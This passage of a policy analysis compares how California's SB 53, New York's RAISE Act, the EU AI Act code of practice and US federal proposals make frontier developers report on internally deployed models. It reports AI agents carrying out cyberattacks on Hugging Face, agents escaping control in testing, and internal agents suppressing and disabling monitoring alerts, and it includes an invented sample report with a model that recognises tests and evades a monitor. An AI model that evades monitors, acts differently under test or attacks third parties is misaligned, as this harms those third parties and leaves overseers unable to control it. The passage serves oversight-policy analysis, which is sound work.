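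The next month, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to be broadened. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security and expose its confidential information. This requirement would cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face, even if no one was hurt.

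Employees are another possible source of information. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish or silence "covered employees" who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a superior or colleague with authority to deal with the problem. Large developers must also provide a way to report anonymously inside the company, and must give the employee who reported monthly updates on the company's investigation.

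But "covered employees" means only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed something alarming while using a new model to write code might not qualify. The Assembly's amendments also removed contractors. SB 53 doesn't list journalists among the people employees can safely speak to, so it offers little to the OpenAI and Anthropic insiders in Mills's report who went to the press. They may have some protection under California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

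From January 2027, Cal OES must give the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for employee reports. Neither report has to include anything from the internal-use summaries, name a company or describe an unreleased model. If Cal OES applies the law's definition strictly, its first report could leave out the Hugging Face attack, although the attack is public knowledge.

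A large frontier developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The Assembly's amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. Even for a company that barely passes the revenue test, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. A company that expected a secret lead to be worth billions would have little financial reason to give it up, though its executives might still fear the publicity of a lawsuit.

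### New York's differences

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, started out quite different from SB 53. The version described in Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* included a yearly independent audit. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. That amendment, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, replaced the earlier act with one based closely on California's and removed the audit. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also begins in 2027 but includes audits.

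New York's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are nearly identical to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls them identical, but New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, while California requires only a description of its approach. The two laws' definitions of deployment, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident are the same in substance, so New York's law has the same gaps on supervised misuse and faster research.

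The New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) has somewhat stronger rules on confidential reports. A developer needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services to file its internal-use summaries on a schedule other than every three months. The office can forward the summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the state attorney general where appropriate. The public still can't obtain them, but more than one part of the government can learn what is in them, which matters if the purpose is to prevent a company and a single set of officials from sharing a secret.

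New York gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when a company determines that an incident has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe one has. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) adds that companies must warn the police or another authority within 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger, and that this warning doesn't replace the 72-hour report. The shorter deadline would help with an attack like the one on Hugging Face only if the attack met the narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

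New York also requires large frontier developers to identify themselves. They can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which they must renew at least every two years. The New York State Senate's *§ 1428. Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires the statement to include the company's names and addresses and its contacts for official questions. A privately held company also has to list everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it, or did in the past five years. This may help officials work out who controls a developer, but the statute doesn't require any information about its models. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

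Penalties for other violations can reach $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. New York's law doesn't include whistleblower protection of its own. It applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A popular product easily meets that condition, but a company might argue that the law doesn't cover a model used only by its staff in San Francisco.

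The most promising difference is that New York's new office can make rules. A. 9449 allows the office to consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. It might be able to ask for a list of major internal models, or for the test results behind a summary, without a new law. SB 53 lets Cal OES accept compliance with equivalent federal rules on incident reporting, but gives it no comparable rulemaking power. New York's yearly report, due from January 2028, can also include "any information that the office deems relevant to frontier model safety", so the report could discuss internal models in general terms, though it can't reveal trade secrets.

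By late November 2026, the Department of Financial Services had opened a registration portal and issued guidance with quarterly deadlines for the internal-use summaries, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The guidance makes the deadlines firmer but doesn't change what the law requires companies to summarise.

The table gives the position for a model that a large frontier developer uses internally and has not deployed.

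| What outsiders might want to know | California | New York, from 1 January 2027 | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the model exists | No direct duty. A summary or incident report may reveal it. | The same. The disclosure statement covers the company, not its models. | The state office, if anyone |
| What it can do | Only as far as the company includes this in a risk summary | The same | The state office, confidentially |
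| What the company uses it for | No general duty. An incident report states whether internal use was involved. | The same | The state office, confidentially |
| Its risks | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | The same, but the office must agree to another schedule | Cal OES in California. In New York, the new office, which may inform other agencies. |
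| Serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Within 72 hours, with a 24-hour warning for imminent danger | The state office; the police or another authority for the 24-hour warning |

### Testing the three gaps

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies three weaknesses in American and European rules: unclear scope, fixed reporting dates and unequal information. Kwon and Casper wrote it in January, before New York finalised its act, but the final text has all three weaknesses.

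Kwon and Casper's main example of unclear scope is the phrase "extensively internally", which neither law defines. It could refer to the number of staff using a model, the hours they use it or how much the company relies on the results. They describe extensive use as the threshold that triggers a company's obligations, but this seems too broad because the phrase appears only in the part of the framework about reviewing assessments before a decision to use a model. The duties to manage internal risks and to send summaries refer to "internal use" without requiring that it be extensive, so a company can't avoid sending summaries by claiming that only a few people use its model.

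"Internal use" has no definition either, and this could matter more. Asking a half-trained model to solve test problems might be use, or it might be part of building the model. Kwon and Casper point out that the line between use and development is especially hard to draw when a model does AI research, because the same work is useful to the company and helps develop the next model. A company that wanted to report less could label much of this work as development. That argument would be weaker for a model that has been writing the company's code for months.

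Fixed dates are a problem because an internal model can keep changing. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then trains it further and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March the system may be able to do much more, though no single change was large. Both laws let the company decide when a model is "substantially modified" enough to require disclosure, so it could treat each change as too small to count.

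The text is weaker than this example suggests, because a substantial modification requires a new transparency report only when the company deploys the modified model. If the company only uses the model internally, it has no duty to publish anything, even if it openly admits that the model has changed radically. The change might appear in the next internal-use summary if the company has assessed its risks.

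The information gap is the most damaging of the three. Outsiders learn about a released model from customers, researchers and rivals, none of whom can use an internal one. For internal models, officials depend on summaries that a company writes about itself, without the underlying test data. Kwon and Casper note that neither law provides an independent way to verify these summaries. Officials need to know which models the leading developers have and how strong they are. New York's register identifies only the companies, which were already largely known.

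New York expressly lets its office share internal-use summaries with other agencies, but California's list of reports that can be shared leaves them out. Kwon and Casper overlook this important difference when they treat the two states' sharing rules as broadly similar.

### Enforcement and federal opposition

The number of summaries companies have filed in California isn't public. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the secure portal for submitting them but gives no count. A developer on the standard schedule should have filed about three by the end of November 2026.

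California's best-known action against a developer relies on laws older than SB 53. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports claims of unfair or fraudulent business practices and public nuisance, and doesn't mention a claim under SB 53. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones. These remedies could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53's penalties.

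The case is also some evidence of how little the state knows. Bonta's office had opened an investigation and sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena in September. The office alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but didn't answer detailed questions about them. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes the complaint, via the news site CyberScoop, as describing OpenAI's response to the subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep sharing information with Bonta's office. It also said that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem.

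Bonta may not have seen OpenAI's internal-use summaries, since they go to Cal OES and SB 53 doesn't expressly let the office pass them on to him. Even if he had, they might not have covered incidents too small to count as catastrophic risks. Companies haven't reliably disclosed this information voluntarily. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*, a Reuters report, notes that OpenAI and other companies often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

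The Associated Press also reports a case that sounds closer to SB 53's definition. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If this involved deception and materially increased catastrophic risk, OpenAI had to report it within 15 days of discovering it. Outsiders would find it hard to learn whether OpenAI reported it, because incident reports are also exempt from the public records law.

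New York has no enforcement record yet because its law hasn't taken effect. The state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review.

The federal government could still weaken both laws. Mondaq reports that President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". California Attorney General Bonta's office says it opposed three federal attempts to prevent states from regulating AI (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November 2026, SB 53 was still in force and New York was registering developers, but bills in Congress might replace the state rules with national ones.

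Even without a new federal law, SB 53 also makes two exceptions for the federal government. It doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal agency, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activity. New York's amended act has only the second exception. A company working with the White House on a secret model, as in Kokotajlo's scenario, might therefore be allowed to tell California even less than one working alone.

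## What the European Union requires to be reported

In the European Union, a company may have to tell officials about a model before training is finished, which neither California nor New York requires. The more revealing reports come later, mostly when the company puts the model on the European market. It is an open legal question whether a model that never leaves the company can trigger those reports.

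### A binding law and a voluntary code

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, legally requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The code of practice explains how they can do this. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), thirteen independent experts wrote the code, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders.

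Signing is voluntary, and the European Commission says the code creates no obligations beyond those in the Act. A company that signs gets a simpler way to show that it complies with the Act, though following the code isn't conclusive proof. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance by other means, probably under closer scrutiny.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced models in capability and could significantly affect the European market, for instance by endangering public safety. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. The Act has no revenue test, but a company can try to persuade the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. In a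 statement reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the code's chairs said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face these duties.

### Notification during training

Under Article 52, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the systemic-risk criterion or the company learns that it will. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines apply this even while the company is still planning the model. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes their reasoning that training a large model requires "the upfront allocation of compute resources", so the company can forecast whether it will cross the threshold. For example, a company that has reserved enough chips for a run of 10^26 operations knows before it starts that the model will pass the threshold of 10^25.

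The notification must state the estimated amount of computing and how it was calculated, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Officials therefore learn that a large model is coming and roughly how large it is. That is more than officials in California or New York will learn from any regular filing, but they can't tell much from it about what the model will be able to do, because better algorithms can make a later model much stronger with the same computing power.

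The duty also has an important limit for unreleased models. The European Commission describes it as covering models "to be placed on the EU market", so a company that never intended to release a model in Europe could argue that it had nothing to notify. A company that hadn't decided could perhaps argue the same, at least for a while.

### What signatories tell the AI Office

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains the code's fullest rules. A signatory first writes a framework explaining how it will find and manage systemic risks. The framework must take account of the models the company is developing or using as well as those it sells, and "use" includes the company's own use. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy of the framework.

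In the framework, the company defines tiers of danger for each major risk, mainly by what a model can do. It must then estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. If a company forecast when it would exceed tier three, officials could infer that one of its models had already reached tier three, even if no model that strong was on sale.

The code also comes closer than the American laws to the worry about power. Signatories must always analyse four risks:

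- attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- humans losing control of a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

Signatories must also consider other risks, and the chapter's examples include "risks from concentration of power". It lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. A signatory therefore ought at least to consider faster AI research, which California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out. But the company makes this assessment itself, and it might conclude that its own growing power is not a systemic risk.

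Measure 1.2 extends risk assessment to the model's whole lifecycle, including training. The signatory chooses trigger points, such as a certain amount of computing or a wider group of users, and runs fairly light tests at each one. If the results are worrying, it has to look further. Under Measure 4.2, it may continue to develop or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It has therefore promised not to use a model internally that it considers too dangerous. It doesn't have to send the AI Office the test results as they come in, but it has to keep records, which the office can request.

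Before placing a model on the market, a company must complete a full assessment and a Model Report, a detailed document on that model's safety. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable. Measure 7.1 also requires the company to describe how it has used the model and expects to use it, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". Of all the rules in force, this one comes closest to requiring a company to disclose whether its AI is building its successor.

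Officials can also learn something about an unreleased model from the report on a released one. The report must describe in general terms how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems, and how more advanced models may differ. It must also mention new discoveries that change the assessment of risk, such as an architecture that makes much better use of computing power.

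The public sees less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of their framework and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. In what they send to the AI Office, they may redact only what national security law requires them to. The office is useful for the balance of power because it answers to neither the company nor the White House. But if the American government classified a project, the company could lawfully redact much of what Europe most needed to know.

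Measure 7.6 requires an update when something seriously undermines the company's case that the risks are acceptable. Examples include further training, new tools, more computing power for running the model, and a material change in how anyone uses it. Kwon and Casper note that the company decides what counts as material. If the company deliberately changes a model and puts the new version on the market, it must complete the update before the release. For a change that stays inside the company, the deadline is only "a reasonable amount of time".

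Whether a company must report a stronger internal model then depends largely on whether it is a new version of one that the AI Office already has a report on. The Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run and includes everything the same company does to the model afterwards, PPC Land reports. Suppose a company releases a model in March and by June has trained it much further for its own researchers. That looks like the same model, so the company should update its report if the change is material. If it instead starts a new pretraining run, it has a new model, and on the ordinary reading no Model Report is due until it puts that model on the market. Companies often start a new run for a new generation anyway, so their best model could go unreported until its release even if they weren't trying to avoid reporting it.

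Incident reports don't depend on a release in the same way, because signatories promise to track and report serious incidents along the entire lifecycle. The deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out;
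- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

The cybersecurity category has no minimum number of injuries or dollar amount. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which fell outside California's law, would seem to fit it. The company also has to analyse the root cause and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

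The table shows the timing under the ordinary reading, in which a company places a model on the market only when it makes the model available to others.

| Report or duty | When it starts | What it covers before release |
|---|---|---|
| Notification (the Act) | Within two weeks of knowing that the model meets or will meet the criterion | The model's existence and size, if the company plans a European release |
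| Framework | The company approves it within four weeks of notifying and at least two weeks before market placement. The AI Office gets it within five business days of approval. | General procedures and forecasts |
| Light testing | At trigger points from training onwards | Results stay in the company unless the AI Office asks |
| Model Report | At market placement, or up to 15 business days later if the office accepts an interim report | Nothing on a new model, except what a report on an older one reveals |
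| Updates to the Model Report | After a material change, and usually every six months for the company's best models on the market | New internal versions of a model already on the market |
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days after the company learns of its model's involvement | Incidents during training and internal use, if the Act covers the model |

### Whether internal use counts as market placement

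*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), by Stix's co-author Matteo Pistillo, makes the most thorough argument that the Act already covers most unreleased models in use. It starts by distinguishing an AI model from an AI system. A system, such as a coding agent with access to a company's files, is a model together with the software that lets it do things. Article 2(1) applies the Act to companies that place systems on the market or "put them into service" in the EU. Article 3(11) defines putting into service to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". So a company can bring a system under the Act just by using it in the EU.

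For general-purpose models, however, Article 2(1) mentions only placing them on the market. The contrary reading is based on this wording, and it is a serious one because notification and Model Reports are duties about models. Article 3(63) supports it by excluding models used for research, development or prototyping before market placement from the definition of a general-purpose model. Recital 97, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law, also supports it. It says the duties should apply once a model is on the market, and should not apply when a company uses its own model "for purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

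Pistillo's best reply comes from the same recital, which also says that when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. A model is of little use on its own, so a company that wants its model to do research will build a system by connecting it to code, computers and data. If using that system internally counts as putting it into service, the model is legally on the market from the day that use begins. He adds that the opposite result would be perverse, since the Act would cover a company's weaker internal systems but not those built on its strongest models.

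He also argues, more broadly, that "placing on the market" could include supplying a model for use in one's own business. The Commission's guidelines list a model "used for internal processes" among their examples. But Pistillo concedes that this reading would leave hardly any difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

Signatories must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they place a model on the market. If internal use counts as placing a model on the market, they would have to submit a full report on an unreleased model as soon as staff in Europe began working with it. Kwon and Casper agree that building a model into a system brings it under the Act, yet they describe the general framework as the main document for internal systems. The code's mention of "use" can't settle whether internal use counts, because the Commission insists that the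 code doesn't extend the Act.

Pistillo's argument is weakest on the exception for purely internal processes, which he quotes in a footnote but doesn't answer. A company that uses a model to build the products it sells can hardly claim that this work is inessential to those products. But a company that had stopped selling and used the model only to train a successor, which is the case the AI Futures Project fears most, would have a better claim to the exception. Pistillo also accepts that a recital can't override an article, and he uses this principle against a different recital that would widen the research exemption. An opponent could use the same principle against him, since his main argument depends on Recital 97 to stretch the wording of Article 2(1) on models.

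Two research exemptions complicate the reporting rules further. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo thinks this exemption ends when internal use begins, though he is unsure which stages of training it covers. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a company develops and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A general model that also writes code for products clearly has more than one purpose, but a model built only to do AI research is harder to classify.

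Pistillo borrows a test from EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small experiments under controlled conditions from research aimed at a product. Under this test, training a deliberately flawed model to study how it misbehaves would be science, while finding ways to use the company's chips more efficiently would be product development. The test is imperfect. He points out that some pure science is enormous, such as CERN's experiments, and that EU data protection law counts even applied and privately funded research as scientific.

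The Act probably covers a model that European staff use to develop products for sale, but may well not cover one that a company builds and uses only for AI research. Pistillo calls the question open, and his memorandum is a preprint that had not yet gone through review.

### A model that stays in the United States

Suppose a company in San Francisco trains a model with 10^26 operations. Its American staff use the model to design the next one, and the company has no plan to release the first model in Europe. Even on Pistillo's reading, Article 3(11) doesn't cover this, because the company isn't using the system "in the Union". The Act also applies to people and organisations in the EU who use AI systems, but nobody in the EU uses this one. If the company gave its Paris office access, both provisions could apply.

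Finally, Article 2(1) covers foreign companies where "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Pistillo gives the example of a foreign company that runs a system internally outside the EU and shares the resulting research with its staff in Europe, who then use it. An email with the system's results might be enough to bring the company under this provision. In the San Francisco case, the company could avoid that by keeping the results in the United States.

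This route could in theory reach much further. European mathematicians, for instance, can read and build on the manuscripts from OpenAI's unreleased model. If that counts as using the output in the EU, publishing a system's work would bring the system under the Act. But this provision concerns systems, and it is doubtful that it would also trigger the notification and Model Report that apply to models. Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market when the company puts its system into service, which again means use in the Union.

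The Commission would probably get no report specifically about the San Francisco model. If the company had signed the code and sold other models in Europe, it would still have to keep its framework and forecasts up to date, and its Model Reports on those products would have to include some information about more advanced models. Officials might work out that a much stronger model existed, but they couldn't count on learning its test scores or what the company was doing with it.

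### Signatories and enforcement

The European Commission (2025) publishes a list of the companies that have signed the code. As the AI Futures Project reported, the leading American developers said in 2025 that they would follow it, except Meta, which refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the Act. Its refusal mainly means the AI Office can't simply check its conduct against the code's measures.

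The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. It promised that during that year it would not reproach signatories of the Code of Practice who were acting in good faith but hadn't yet carried out every commitment. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and it can also impose fines. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

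It is unclear how the Commission has used these powers since they began in August 2026. The code promises to keep what companies send to the AI Office confidential, so the office could have asked a company about an unreleased model without the public hearing of it. The Hugging Face attack took place in July, a few weeks before the Commission could use the powers. OpenAI's disclosure in October that its internal agents had been able to disable monitoring came after the powers began, and would be a good test of whether the Commission thinks the Act covers internal use.

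The AI Futures Project puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of revenue, so a company with annual revenue of $20 billion could owe $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. For an especially serious violation, the Commission could block the company's models from the European market.

Both threats depend on the company wanting European customers, and the AI Futures Project expects companies near AGI to lose interest in them. Under the ordinary reading, a company that stopped releasing frontier models in Europe would no longer have to submit Model Reports on them. It might refuse to pay a fine, claim a national security exemption, or leave the EU. While the company still wants European customers, the Commission can ask questions that go well beyond what the company volunteers, and this is its best chance to learn about a model that will never go on sale.

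## Proposals for fuller reports on internal models

The laws in force mostly require companies to describe the dangers of their internal models. An outsider would need other information to judge how far those models are ahead of the public ones. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper from the research organisation MATS, lists in detail what companies could report. Some of the federal proposals of 2026 would give officials some of this information, while others would barely cover internal models.

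### A specimen report

Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if staff use it for "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes the company's AI research, development or infrastructure. Unlike Stix and colleagues, they include models that customers can also use. Including released models makes sense for safety, since a released model that writes training code can do as much damage in that role as an unreleased one. It is less helpful for the balance of power, because a company could fill in the whole report about a model that is already public.

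The table shows their fifteen questions beside a short sample report. The company (Larkfield), its public model (Heron 1), its unreleased model (Heron 2) and all the figures are invented.

| Category | What the company would disclose | Invented entry for Heron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the model relates to public ones | New pretraining run, not a variant of Heron 1 |
| | Scores on a few public tests relevant to automating AI research | SWE-Bench Pro: 88 per cent (Heron 1: 71) |
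| | Share of the company's own AI use that runs on internally deployed models | 64 per cent, average for September |
| | Broad differences in ability from public models | Completed 9 of 10 simulated network attacks (Heron 1: 3) |
| Usage | Kinds of task | Writing training code, generating training data, evaluating other models |
| | How long it works without human steering | Usually several hours |
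| | Share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, and how | 35 per cent, by reading the code |
| Safety measures | Safeguards in place | Automated monitor on all outputs, logs of every session |
| | Stress tests of the safeguards | Testers got past the monitor in 2 of 40 attempts |
| | Results of tests for misalignment and ease of monitoring | Recognised tests as tests in 30 per cent of cases |
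| Governance | Prohibited uses | Changing its own weights, unsupervised access to customer data |
| | Rules and reporting channels for staff | Acceptable-use policy, incident hotline |
| | Behaviour the company watches for, and its planned response | Tampering with monitors; staff end the session and investigate |
| | How the company reviews its practices | Every quarter and after each incident |
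| | Who has access | About 420 research staff; 12 senior staff can use a version that never refuses |

The comparison with public models is the most direct evidence of a lead. A government that had tested its defences against Heron 1 would learn from the line on simulated attacks that they might not be good enough. The test scores are less dramatic but easier to compare across companies. SWE-Bench Pro is a public test of software engineering, and developers routinely publish their scores on it when they release a model. In the invented example, Heron 2 fails 12 per cent of the tasks and Heron 1 fails 29 per cent.

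Such scores become less useful as models approach the maximum, which Charnock and colleagues think may already be happening on the tests they suggest. If Heron 1 scored 97 per cent and Heron 2 scored 99, Heron 2's lead would look trivial even though it failed only a third as often. A company would then have to report results on harder tests, and outsiders could compare those results only if its rivals used the same tests.

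Knowing how the two models are related also helps. A fine-tuned variant of a public model is probably fairly close to what customers have, whereas a new pretraining run suggests a new generation. This distinction also largely determines whether a signatory of the EU code must tell the AI Office about a stronger internal model.

Charnock and colleagues ask what share of a company's own AI use runs on internally deployed models, because a model given more computing power can achieve far more than its training alone would suggest. A sudden rise in that share could also mean that the company is handing its research over to AI. But their definition of internal deployment can include released models, so the figure cannot show whether a company has a hidden lead. Larkfield could report 64 per cent without having any unreleased model. Separate figures for released and unreleased models would solve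 this.

The answers on usage mainly show what a company is doing with its lead. Heron 2 works for hours at a time on the code that will train its successor, and human experts check only about a third of the changes to the training process, so Larkfield's lead might grow. The long sessions also suggest that the model is capable, since staff would be unlikely to leave a weak one alone for that long.

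Most of the answers on safety and governance would reveal little about the size of a lead. The last one is important because it shows that twelve people at Larkfield can use a powerful model that never refuses, the kind of situation that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about in their work on coups. Neither California nor New York requires a company to report how many people have that kind of access.

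The list omits two useful facts: the date when staff started using the model and how much faster the company's research has become. Without the date, a reader can't tell whether Larkfield is two weeks or eight months ahead of what it sells. On research speed, Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic has volunteered a similar figure, estimating that its staff were on average four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview. Such estimates come from people with a stake in the answer, but a rival or a government would still learn more from one than from a description of Larkfield's incident hotline.

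Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing only high-level summaries of the reports and sharing sensitive details, such as how the company divides its computing power, confidentially with regulators or trusted outsiders. They propose reporting new test scores after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They expect most companies to manage this, because developers already run the tests for public releases. Anthropic published detailed results for Mythos, including a big jump in hacking ability, before releasing it.

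### How the main proposals compare

Congress had not passed any of the federal proposals by late November 2026. The most detailed bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte of California introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. On 10 August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a law. According to the blueprint, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published their own.

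The table covers only what each proposal would require for a model like Heron 2, which staff use and customers don't.

| | Charnock and colleagues | FRONTIER Act | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Research paper; companies could adopt the list voluntarily | House bill | Policy proposal, not yet a bill |
| Trigger | A major internal update, or the passing of 90 days | The end of each reporting period; a critical safety incident | The end of each quarter; a material change in the automation of AI research |
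| Content | The fifteen items above | A summary of an assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use | How much AI research runs without people, and how people check it |
| Recipient | The public for summaries; regulators or trusted outsiders for details | A new Under Secretary of Commerce, and state attorneys general who opt in | The federal regulator; the public gets summaries of one category |
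| Deadline | At most 90 days between test scores | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule; 72 hours for incidents | Every quarter; four business days for material changes |
| Consequence | None of its own | Up to $1 million per violation per day; emergency orders | Penalties for knowingly false statements or missing records; emergency orders |
| What the reader learns | That the model exists, what it can do and what it is for | Its risks, with capability mostly left to inference | Its part in AI research; government tests would show its capability |

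### Risk summaries under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, much as California does. Larkfield would therefore not have to publish a transparency report on Heron 2 while only its staff used the model. If it then gave the model to a few partners who had agreed to keep it confidential for security reasons, it could send the report to the Under Secretary and delay publication until it released the model more openly.

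Changes to an internal model wouldn't require a public report either. The bill defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as adding a new feature or releasing its weights. Larkfield could retrain Heron 2 every week for its own researchers without making a substantial modification.

The bill's regular report on internal models is again a summary of catastrophic risks, with slightly stronger wording than in California. Larkfield would need the Under Secretary's agreement to file less often than every three months, just as it would need the state office's agreement in New York. The bill also requires "a summary of an assessment", which mostly closes the loophole created by the word "any" in California's law. The published safety framework would have to explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally, and the bill drops the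 vague word "extensively".

The FRONTIER Act also changes the definition of catastrophic risk slightly. It keeps California's thresholds for casualties and damage but adds help with developing or releasing a cyber weapon, if that help isn't publicly available. The help counts even if humans closely supervise the model. If an executive had Heron 2 build a tool that could cause a billion dollars' worth of damage, that could be a reportable risk under the Act, although it seems to fall outside California's definition. Faster AI research would still not count by itself.

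The bill clearly handles incidents better than California's law does. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, and so does theft of the weights. A company would probably have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. The report would have to state whether internal use was involved. Members of the public could also report incidents confidentially. Worried employees could use this channel, but the bill would not protect them from being fired for it.

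More people could receive the reports than in California, because any state attorney general could opt in to receive the internal-use summaries and the incident reports. That would make it harder for a company and a single federal office to keep the information secret. But the yearly report to Congress, due from January 2028, would contain only anonymised and combined information about incidents, and nothing from the internal-use summaries.

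A company that refused to file for a year could owe $365 million, since each day counts as a separate violation. The bill is weaker against misleading summaries, because its ban on knowingly inaccurate statements applies only to transparency reports, which companies don't have to write about internal models. California, by contrast, bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a company makes them. General federal law punishes lying to officials, but a prosecutor would have to prove the lie, and a summary can be misleading without containing a lie.

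The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says the bill sorts companies into tiers and applies the internal-use summaries to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. This covers some companies that California's revenue test misses, but a company with no revenue would still be exempt, however much it spent.

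The Under Secretary could also raise the thresholds but not lower them. That is odd, because as algorithms improve, a company might within a few years train a model as capable as Heron 2 with fewer than 10^26 operations and not have to report it. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the regulator to adjust the threshold regularly and eventually replace it with a definition based on capability.

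Developers in the top tier, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed outside assessor. The assessor would examine internal use, among other things, and report at least every six months. If an internal model's new capabilities made the last report's conclusions wrong, the assessor would have seven days to tell the Under Secretary. This is the closest the bill comes to requiring reports on capability itself, but it applies only if the capability changes the assessor's view of catastrophic risk.

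Officials might get more information from the ordinary summaries. The FRONTIER Act allows the Under Secretary to set "the approaches, formats, and procedures" for reports. A bold official could prescribe a form that includes the capability questions from Charnock's list. Companies would probably object that the power to set a format doesn't include the power to require new content, and Trahan's office describes the bill's rulemaking powers as narrow.

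### Emergency orders over internal use

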